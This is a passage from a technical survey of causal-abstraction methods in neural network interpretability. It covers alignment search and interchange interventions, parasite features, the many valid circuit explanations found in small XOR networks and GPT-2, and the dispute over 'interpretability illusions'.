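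The resulting map is reversible and predicts every swap correctly, but it does so because the builder used the algorithm to write it. The network only has to keep the prompts distinct and be able to output either name.

The fifth assumption is necessary because a causal abstraction must also give the right result when nobody intervenes. Without a swap, translating a state and then translating it back changes nothing, so the network produces its usual answer, right or wrong. But IIA counts only runs with a swap, so the experiments could include networks that the theorem doesn't cover. An untrained Pythia model can score 1 on IIA and still fail on the same prompts without a swap. Comparing IIA with ordinary accuracy exposes these cases, but it doesn't help when the network does the task correctly, because every algorithm for the task can then pass.

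### Small networks and simpler maps

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same-or-different task with three kinds of map. The identity map generally did worst. It leaves the units as they are, so the search can only group them. Rotations gave the pattern that Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found, in which scores for whether each pair matched were high in early layers and much lower in the last. With the flexible map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer.

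The rotations had seemed to show where in the network the information about whether the two items in each pair were the same was available, but that evidence disappeared with the flexible map. This is to be expected, because if a high-level model abstracts a network, the match carries over to any one-to-one recoding of that network, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains. So a match alone can't identify one place or format as the real one.

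The most flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% on small networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps began to succeed too. The largest Pythia model, which started to do the names task at around training step 3,000, showed the same trend. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before that step, while one- and two-layer maps did so only later. Rotation scores roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 1 only at the end. Training evidently changed something that the eight-layer map's scores did not reflect.

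On the same-or-different task, the high-level model that stores only the identity of the first object scored near 50% with every map, although the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the limits of their search. With only 1,000 training examples, the flexible map scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never passed 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. The network represents different objects differently, but it places inputs close together when they have the same answers to "is the first pair the same?" and "is the second pair the same?", so a map would need to make much finer distinctions to tell those inputs apart.

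The most worrying experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. P, Q and R stand for whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The task is to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". An algorithm that follows the first formula has "P and Q" and "Q and R" as its intermediate variables, while one that follows the second has "Q" and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and some to use the second, by adjusting the weights until swaps of chosen units had the effects that the algorithm predicts. They then tested both kinds of network against both algorithms. The table gives approximate IIA in the second layer.

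| Algorithm built into the network | Description tested | Linear map | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | The same | 1 | 1 |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) | 0.75 | Almost 1 |
| Q and (P or R) | The same | 1 | 1 |
| Q and (P or R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 0.65 | 1 |

The linear maps, which were essentially rotations, identified the right algorithm both times, but the flexible map barely distinguished the two algorithms. These networks do the task perfectly, so their ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

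### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers made similar arguments about physical objects decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object implements any program of a simple kind, and John Searle argued along the same lines in 1992. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock whose atoms are never arranged in quite the same way twice runs this program if we label its state in the first second A, in the next second B, then A again, and so on. Searle's best-known example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its moving molecules has the right structure.

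David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such labels cover only what the rock happened to do. A system that implements a program must also be disposed to do the right thing from states it never entered. If the program's state has several parts, the system must have a separate part for each, with the right causal relations between them.

Causal abstraction meets both demands, since a swap tests what would have happened and each variable has its own coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore see the theorem as an even stronger version of the old argument, one that applies to their own account of implementation and plausibly to all the earlier causal accounts. Each coordinate of a contrived map may depend on every unit in a layer, so one could object that these coordinates aren't real parts of the network. The same objection would rule out the variables that alignment search finds in trained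 networks, because a coordinate of a rotation may also depend on every unit.

The theorem is also a problem for the proposal that units inherit their content from the variables they realize. If a network that does a task implements every algorithm for it, then on this proposal it represents every middle variable in those algorithms. The networks in the table would represent both "P or R" and "P and Q", regardless of which algorithm they had learned.

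Geiger, Harding and Icard consider two ways to rule out contrived maps. One is to require that a network's parts be "natural" in some deep sense, which is hard to define. The other is to decide on independent grounds what the network's states represent, and to accept only maps consistent with that. Shagrir's view of logic gates takes this second approach. His view may well be right, but if so, researchers need to know what the states represent before they can identify the computation, so they can't use the computation to find out what the states represent.

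### The case for linear maps

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each variable in a subspace of a layer's activations. One reason to believe it is that a later layer can read a direction in a single step. If information takes several steps to extract, a flexible map may perform computations that the network never does. Neuroscientists give a similar reason for preferring linear readouts of brain activity.

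Further support for the hypothesis comes from studies, listed by Geiger, Harding and Icard, that used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar, among other things. This support is weaker than it looks, because the studies assumed that linear methods would find whatever variables were there.

Some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, are known exceptions. They learn to repeat the sequence by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a distance along that direction. Two copies of a symbol at different positions then lie on the same line, and no rotation can put them in separate coordinates. It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar. Some arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence against the hypothesis, but Geiger, Harding and Icard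 don't, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle. When they wrote, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly.

A test restricted to rotations can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes searching two versions of a language model for the carried digit in four-digit problems. Swapping the best subspace gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version and 12.5% in the other. The carried digit may not be at the chosen place in the model, or the model may encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

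### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Even linear maps can give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The model also has an added unit that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. This unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything, yet a researcher can find a direction that makes gender seem to control the verb.

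An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above, and that both "the man" and "the woman" have a value of −0.5 on it. In (gender, verb) coordinates, the man is at (−1, −0.5) and the woman at (1, −0.5). The researcher chooses the direction halfway between the two axes and copies the woman's value along it into the run for the man. This adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.5). The verb value is now above zero, so the model continues "the man" with "are". The difference in gender has changed the verb value, although no connection in the model leads from gender to verb.

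Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions. They also found the gender-and-verb combination in a real model, Pythia 1B, using rotations followed by a free linear map on just two coordinates.

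The second case could easily have misled someone, unlike the idea that gender controls the number of a verb, which nobody would seriously propose. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it uses a variable for the carried 1. If so, copying this variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

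The team then moved the model's state within the plane that the map had found. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other. For a variable that the model uses, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lie in the region that produces the matching output. Removing the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, little more than removing a random plane did. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence that Llama does not use the plane to add, even though the swap had succeeded.

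### Lessons from the dispute over probes

Another response is to allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers had already debated this about probes, since a powerful enough probe can compute a property itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing, so they judged probes by how much better they did on the real property. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead measured how briefly one can describe the labels using the probe, which accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. Others plotted accuracy against complexity without choosing a single best probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, the dispute was never resolved.

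The same tools can be used on alignment maps. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of grammar in language models, pairs every learned alignment with a control trained on the same sentences with the labels flipped, and reports only the difference between their scores. A map that could fit anything would do equally well on both, so the difference would be zero. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that don't amplify their input in its definition of a representation. This should make some parasite features harder to construct, because the map often has to magnify a small difference to push the output across a boundary. It would not exclude all of them, since a rotation doesn't amplify its input.

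*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends other safeguards. Each high-level variable should have a separate group of low-level variables, maps should score lower if they ignore real causal influences, and experimenters should intervene on several variables at once. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

Complexity limits are partly arbitrary, because nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in IIA justifies. But an inexact limit can still be useful. In the largest Pythia model, simple maps worked only after training, so any reasonable limit would distinguish the trained model from the untrained one.

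### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion but try to show that it isn't a problem. In their view, a network implements every algorithm that some reversible map can align with it, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. Besides understanding a fixed set of observed behaviour, researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training.

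Suppose a child passes the same-or-different test with shapes and faces. If the child is using the three-gate circuit, we would expect the child to pass with up and down arrows too, since the arrows only have to be fed into the same comparison. A map that just lists the right results for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that linear maps may be preferable partly because they are closer to how networks process information, and so more likely to support such predictions. They add that the right restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

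One result from Sutter and colleagues supports this view. In their main experiments, the training and test prompts were different sentences but could share names. When they used different names for training and testing, even the flexible map failed on the untrained model with 410 million weights. It still scored perfectly on the fully trained model, where a rotation also did reasonably well. The earlier success with the untrained model apparently depended on the particular names.

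New inputs of the same kind are a weaker test. The small networks received fresh random numbers at test time, and the flexible map still scored over 80% on the untrained ones and nearly 100% for the wrong algorithm in the table. Sutter and colleagues don't know why these maps generalize so well. You also can't use the network's answers to choose between "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)", because the two formulas agree on every input. A map fitted to the wrong formula might still fail on a new kind of object, as the maps for the untrained language model failed on new names. This is worth testing on networks whose algorithm is already known.

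## A small logic network with many valid explanations

The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues let rival algorithms pass the same test, but rival explanations can also remain possible with much simpler maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could list nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. To explain it, a researcher has to say which simpler logic gates the network combines and which units compute them.

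### Two routes to an explanation

One way to explain a network is to first find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after researchers remove everything else, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and, for each one that worked, every way of reading its units as logic gates. For each unit, they chose a threshold and counted activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0. They accepted a reading if every unit then behaved like its gate on the network's ordinary inputs.

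The other route begins with the algorithm, as alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues started with formulas for XOR and used interchange interventions to test which groups of units could serve as the formulas' intermediate variables. They accepted a match only when its IIA was perfect.

By the first route, they found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. Each allowed about 536 readings on average, for a total of 45,543. By the second route, they tested only two algorithms on this network. Both aligned perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

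A second XOR network of the same size shows how readings can conflict. It contained 59 working circuits, and one of these allowed 24 readings. Here are two of those readings for the units in the first hidden layer. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

| Unit | One reading | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| First | NAND (threshold −0.003) | NOR (threshold 0.321) |
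| Second | NOR (threshold 0.693) | NAND (threshold 0.230) |

Both readings fit because each unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. A low threshold makes the unit a NAND gate, and a high threshold makes it a NOR gate. Both readings give the same formula, in which the answer is 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, but they disagree about which unit computes which gate.

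An intervention would distinguish these readings. Suppose an experimenter runs the circuit on (0, 0) and pastes in the first unit's activation from (0, 1). If the unit computes NAND, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the answer should stay at 0. If it computes NOR, its value falls from 1 to 0, so the answer should become 1. Because these predictions conflict, at least one of the readings must be wrong. The first route cannot detect this because it checks readings only on ordinary inputs.

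The second route does use swaps, and it left far fewer candidates. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in this network. Only four passed, in a total of 12 places, whereas the first route had produced 114,230 readings. Some of the remaining disagreement is only about labels. These are two of the four formulas:

NAND(A, B) and OR(A, B)

not (AND(A, B) or NOR(A, B))

Each variable in the second formula is the opposite of one in the first, and both formulas passed in the same units. This is the same ambiguity as with high and low voltages on the 6502. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and both contain a redundant step. So anyone who ignores labels and prefers short formulas is left with one formula, which still fits the network in two places because either of two units can play the role of OR.

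### What reduced the number of explanations

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on many more networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm aligned rose from 8 to 3,700. The reading counts are underestimates because the team had to skip the largest circuits. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

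When networks of a fixed size were trained to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and then levelled off. A network that computes more gates probably has fewer spare units that could take part in a second explanation. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that aligned with the network, but not the number of places where each one aligned. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of working circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit allowed so many more interpretations that the total number of interpretations more than doubled.

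Choosing the smallest circuit or the simplest algorithm still left more than one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit in a circuit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Large networks

This also happens outside toy networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit for the whole network could end in any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

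In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model's main task was again to work out which of two named people receives an object. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each got every test prompt right with all other connections removed. They shared only 96 connections, about as many as expected by chance.

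Chen and colleagues argue that we should expect this. Roughly, each connection adds a small amount to the gap between the model's scores for the two names. There are so many possible sets of connections that many different sets add up to nearly the same total. The total doesn't have to be exact either, since the model only has to score the right name higher.

One of Chen and colleagues' own results makes the circuits look less independent. Across 20 searches, the circuits shared only 11 of 7,382 connections, but those 11 were enough to get over 90% of the prompts right, so there was a shared core, at least for the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues reply that the core isn't indispensable, because they could find circuits without its three most important connections once they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks. A deeper problem is that a circuit that works alone shows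 what part of the model can do, but the intact model might do the task differently.

Interventions on the intact model can also have more than one explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave small language models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step, in this case the country. One model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz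 chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Yavuz also found a group of 12 neurons that mattered without seeming to carry any relevant content. Setting them to zero lowered a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the group's activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

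### Accounting for every part

Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could be content with many valid explanations. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Having many explanations is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what a unit represents. In one reading in the table, the first unit stands for "the inputs are not both 1", and in the other it stands for "both inputs are 0".

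A stricter test would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Two units can each play the role of OR, and changing either one alone changes the answer, so an explanation would have to include both to pass.

Some of the same researchers tested this requirement in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They used ten kinds of simulated system whose correct high-level descriptions are known, the approach that had made the 6502 study possible. One is a gas of colliding particles, which the gas laws describe, and another is the 6502 itself, which they describe both in terms of logic gates and in terms of instructions. They also wrote incorrect descriptions of each system and checked whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish them from the correct ones.

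Metrics that compare only outputs, or only the information in a system's states, were unreliable. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best overall, but they differed on six harder cases, in which the incorrect description gives the right outputs unless someone intervenes in a particular way. In one case, *x* affects *y* only through *m* according to the description, but the system also has a backup route to *y* through two variables listed as irrelevant. This route has an effect only when those two variables differ.

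IIA detected two of the six errors. The only metrics to detect all six were two versions of a new one, the causal abstraction error. It works as follows:

1. A program sets some of the high-level variables to random values.
2. It puts the matching low-level parts into a randomly chosen state that counts as those values.
3. On some runs, it also overwrites the variables that the description leaves out.
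4. It runs both models, compares the results, and averages the disagreement over many runs.

The other version starts from the low-level parts and translates upwards. Without the third step, both versions missed the backup route and another case with a hidden variable. About 30 interventions were usually enough to detect an incorrect description, but an error that shows up on one input in a hundred would take about 300 to detect with 95% confidence.

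IIA may not have been wrong in every case it missed. One system computes *m* = 2*x* and then *z* = *m* + 3. The incorrect description has *m* = 3*x* and *z* = ⅔*m* + 3. Every swap of *m* has the same effect on *z* in both, so IIA can't distinguish them. The description is wrong if the scale of *m* is fixed in advance, but if the alignment map may rescale *m*, the two are the same description in different units. The researchers fixed all their maps by hand, but someone studying a trained network also has to find the map.

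The third step was also tested less widely than it might seem from the number of systems. Only two of the ten, a logic circuit and a network of genes, have correct descriptions that leave anything out.

### Treating equivalent explanations as one

Many rival explanations may be the same explanation in different forms, as with the two formulas for XOR. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialized. Activations from one kind of input could also replace those from another. In all but the smallest model, the connections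 shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Even repeated searches with the same kind of words gave different circuits, so the search method caused much of the variety. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly showed that the networks used different parts for the two rules.

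*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits are not interchangeable, and in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits from different variants of one task often failed on each other's examples. A model may use several mechanisms for what people call a single task. Researchers therefore have to test whether two working circuits are equivalent rather than assume it.

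*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so the paper proposes a way to estimate equivalence. A researcher makes variants of two networks by altering parts that don't affect the task. If the networks share an explanation, the first network's activations should be no more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is near 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two networks and near 0 if it always can.

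The first test used six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count. The researchers built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting network with a counting network averaged 0.01. On the task with two names, pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 0.73, pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.92, and pairs with one model from each family averaged only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

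The method can show that two networks work alike without anyone knowing how either works. For the same reason, it can't show what any unit represents. Researchers also need to know which parts of a network are safe to alter, which they learn by finding a circuit, and there may be many circuits to find. They must still choose a level of description, too. If "compute XOR" counts as a full explanation, every network that computes XOR is equivalent, but if every activation counts, hardly any two networks are. As with IIA, the result also depends on which alignment maps researchers permit.

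### Stating the assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state the assumptions under which the evidence would single out one explanation. They call these identification assumptions, a term from statistics and economics, and summarize their complaint as "Validation is not identification." A high IIA or a large ablation effect shows that an explanation is consistent with the experiment, but other explanations may be too.

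They propose five rules for papers. Authors should say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports it. They should list their assumptions in a numbered section, and for each main one, test it, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

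To show the need for such rules, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on the inner workings of networks. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None fully tested whether its causal claim could be false, though three did so partly. Five treated a score such as IIA as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and another three partly did so. The two that distinguished the score from the causal claim were both mainly about how such scores fail.

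In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Again, none had a section on identification assumptions. Under a strict rule for settling disagreements, the coders counted 19 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, and under a looser rule they counted 26.

The second audit is much weaker evidence than it appears. The coders had only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they could hardly have found a section on assumptions even if a paper had one. They also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The first audit covered the main texts, but only one person coded it, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random. They accept that neither audit shows how common the problem is.

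The proposal doesn't depend on those numbers, and it would have been useful for the XOR network. Someone who claims that the first unit computes NOR assumes that 0.321 is the right threshold and that the rest of the network treats all activations on the same side of it alike. Another researcher could test this by swapping the unit's activations for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both are below the threshold, so the swap shouldn't change the network's answer. If it does, the claim is wrong, even though it fits all four inputs.

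## A disputed subspace in GPT-2

In the small XOR network, a researcher could choose between two readings of a unit by swapping its activation. In larger networks, researchers often swap values along a learned direction that runs through many units, and a successful swap is then weaker evidence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can produce the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. Some of the researchers who developed alignment search replied that it isn't an illusion.

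### Three units and a dormant route

The smallest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h1 = x  h2 = 0  h3 = x

y = 2 h2 + h3

The network copies its input to its output, apparently through h3. The unit h1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call h2 dormant because it could change the output but is zero for every input.

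Suppose a researcher swaps values along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. A state's position along this direction depends on the sum h1 + h2, which is 1 when the input is 1 and 5 when the input is 5. The swap raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit, which leaves the component perpendicular to the direction unchanged.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
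| Normal run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, with h3 from the run on 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, with the swap along h1 + h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give the predicted output of 5. In the last row, however, h3 still holds 1, and the other 4 comes from h2, which is never active in a normal run. The learned direction needs both h1, which differs between the inputs, and h2, which connects to the output. Swapping either unit alone would do nothing. The gender-and-verb combination in *Parasite Features* has much the same structure. A search that rewards only correct outputs rewards such a combination as much as it rewards h3.

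### The name direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the task with two names. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with John giving something away, so John's name appears twice and the right answer is "Mary". Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which processes each word separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to ignore, and that "Name Mover" heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

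The team used alignment search to learn two directions for whether the repeated name comes first or second, one inside that MLP block and one in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on sentence templates, names, objects and places that they had not used in training. They mainly measured what percentage of the gap between the model's scores for the two names a swap removes. At 100% the gap is closed on average, and above 100% the model tends to favour the wrong name, as it should after a successful swap.

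| Part swapped | MLP block: gap removed | MLP block: IIA | Residual stream: gap removed | Residual stream: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part of the direction | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP block has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activity can't affect anything later. About half of the learned direction lay in these disconnected dimensions. When the team removed that half, most of the effect disappeared, even though that half has no effect by itself. The two kinds of sentence also differed much more along the disconnected half than along the other. These results roughly match the pattern of h1 and h2.

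The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. It is "connected" in the sense that the three main Name Mover heads can read it. It was also close to the direction those heads' attention is most sensitive to (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions), and the team confirmed that the earlier heads write to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running alignment search in the residual stream, where no earlier signal at the same word can bypass the swap, and tracing which components write to and read from any direction it finds.

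In another test, they replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones, trained a new direction there, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. The new direction had an even larger effect than the original. The swap's success evidently depended more on the block's position in the network than on anything the block had learned.

They found a stronger version of the pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Swapping along a learned direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole block did almost nothing. They also studied ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing an MLP block's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, its edits were nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction, and those interventions also failed without their disconnected part. This would explain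 why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

### The case against calling it an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the main check to h3, the unit that is supposed to be the real route. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) can affect the output, so h3 also has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and swapped only the rest, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so by this check the real route is an illusion too.

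The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger. Rescaling also restores the full output for the spurious direction, because both directions then become (0, 2, 1). The check therefore can't distinguish them in this network, so Wu and colleagues' objection holds despite their incorrect number. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

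Their deeper argument is that a distributed code will normally have this structure. The inputs to a network make its activity vary along certain directions, and its later weights ignore certain directions. Training doesn't force these two sets to be neatly separated, so a direction that the network uses will usually have a disconnected part. On this view, Makelov and colleagues found a fact about the geometry of networks, and a good method should be able to find such facts.

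Wu and colleagues compare the three-unit network to a program that computes x − x + x, which contains two copies of the answer, one of which is always cancelled. The arithmetic supports this comparison. The spurious direction, the direction perpendicular to it in the plane of h1 and h2, and h3 are all perpendicular to each other. If a researcher replaces the value for an input of 1 with the value for an input of 5 along one direction at a time, the output changes by +4, −4 and +4 respectively.

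The toy network still works if we keep only the spurious direction and set the other two directions to zero. The state for an input of 1 is then (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output is still 1. So the fact that the network also works without h1 and h2 doesn't show that h3 is the real copy. h3 is special only if we assume that single units are the network's natural parts. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network. They say that GPT-2 is different because a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activity from an MLP block with activity from the residual stream, and because heads and MLP blocks seem to do different kinds of work.

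They also consider whether the MLP block really does contain two signals about the names that cancel out. They think this is unlikely, since the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP block between two communicating components, and even to random weights. This seems to me a valid reason for doubt, but it doesn't rule out cancellation in any particular block.

The reply also disputes the evidence from GPT-2. The model gives the right name about 92% of the time, but swapping along the MLP direction produced the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. They warn that the score gap can mislead, since a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the gap without changing the answer. But the actual gap was much larger, with GPT-2 favouring the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7% of a gap that size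 would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter without reversing the answer on its own.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may have captured nothing more general than "give the other prompt's answer". The analysis of ROME doesn't have this weakness, because its edits came from a different method.

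### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the MLP block, swapping the learned direction removed 46.7% of the gap, while swapping the whole state, which includes that direction, made the gap slightly larger. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have an opposing effect. Here, the other directions would have to widen the gap by about 55% of its original size.

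They also found that the usual training objective for alignment search favours such parts, because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. They tested fourteen models at the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has the same effect as changing the input. On almost all tasks, swapping only the learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. In one small model judging a film review, the effect was three times as large. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

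A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the property. A larger effect than the whole state's also does not prove that a direction is spurious, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had one too (140.7% against 123.6%) and passed the other checks.

### States that a network never reaches by itself

Each value pasted in an interchange intervention comes from a real run, but the combination of pasted and original values may never occur in one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including alignment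 search, produced abnormal states in language models.

Such states are sometimes harmless. In the three-unit network, swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the mismatch between h1 and h3 doesn't matter because h1 affects nothing. The spurious swap gives (3, 2, 1), which is abnormal in a way that activates h2. Grant and colleagues call this second kind of divergence pernicious when it undermines the claim the researcher wants to make. They also show that an abnormal state can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

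To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained alignment search with an added term that pulls each swapped state towards the average of normal states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In small artificial classifiers, training on this term alone cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned alignments worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. The method reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say it can't guarantee that no hidden route remains.

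*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible, instead of those with the largest effect.

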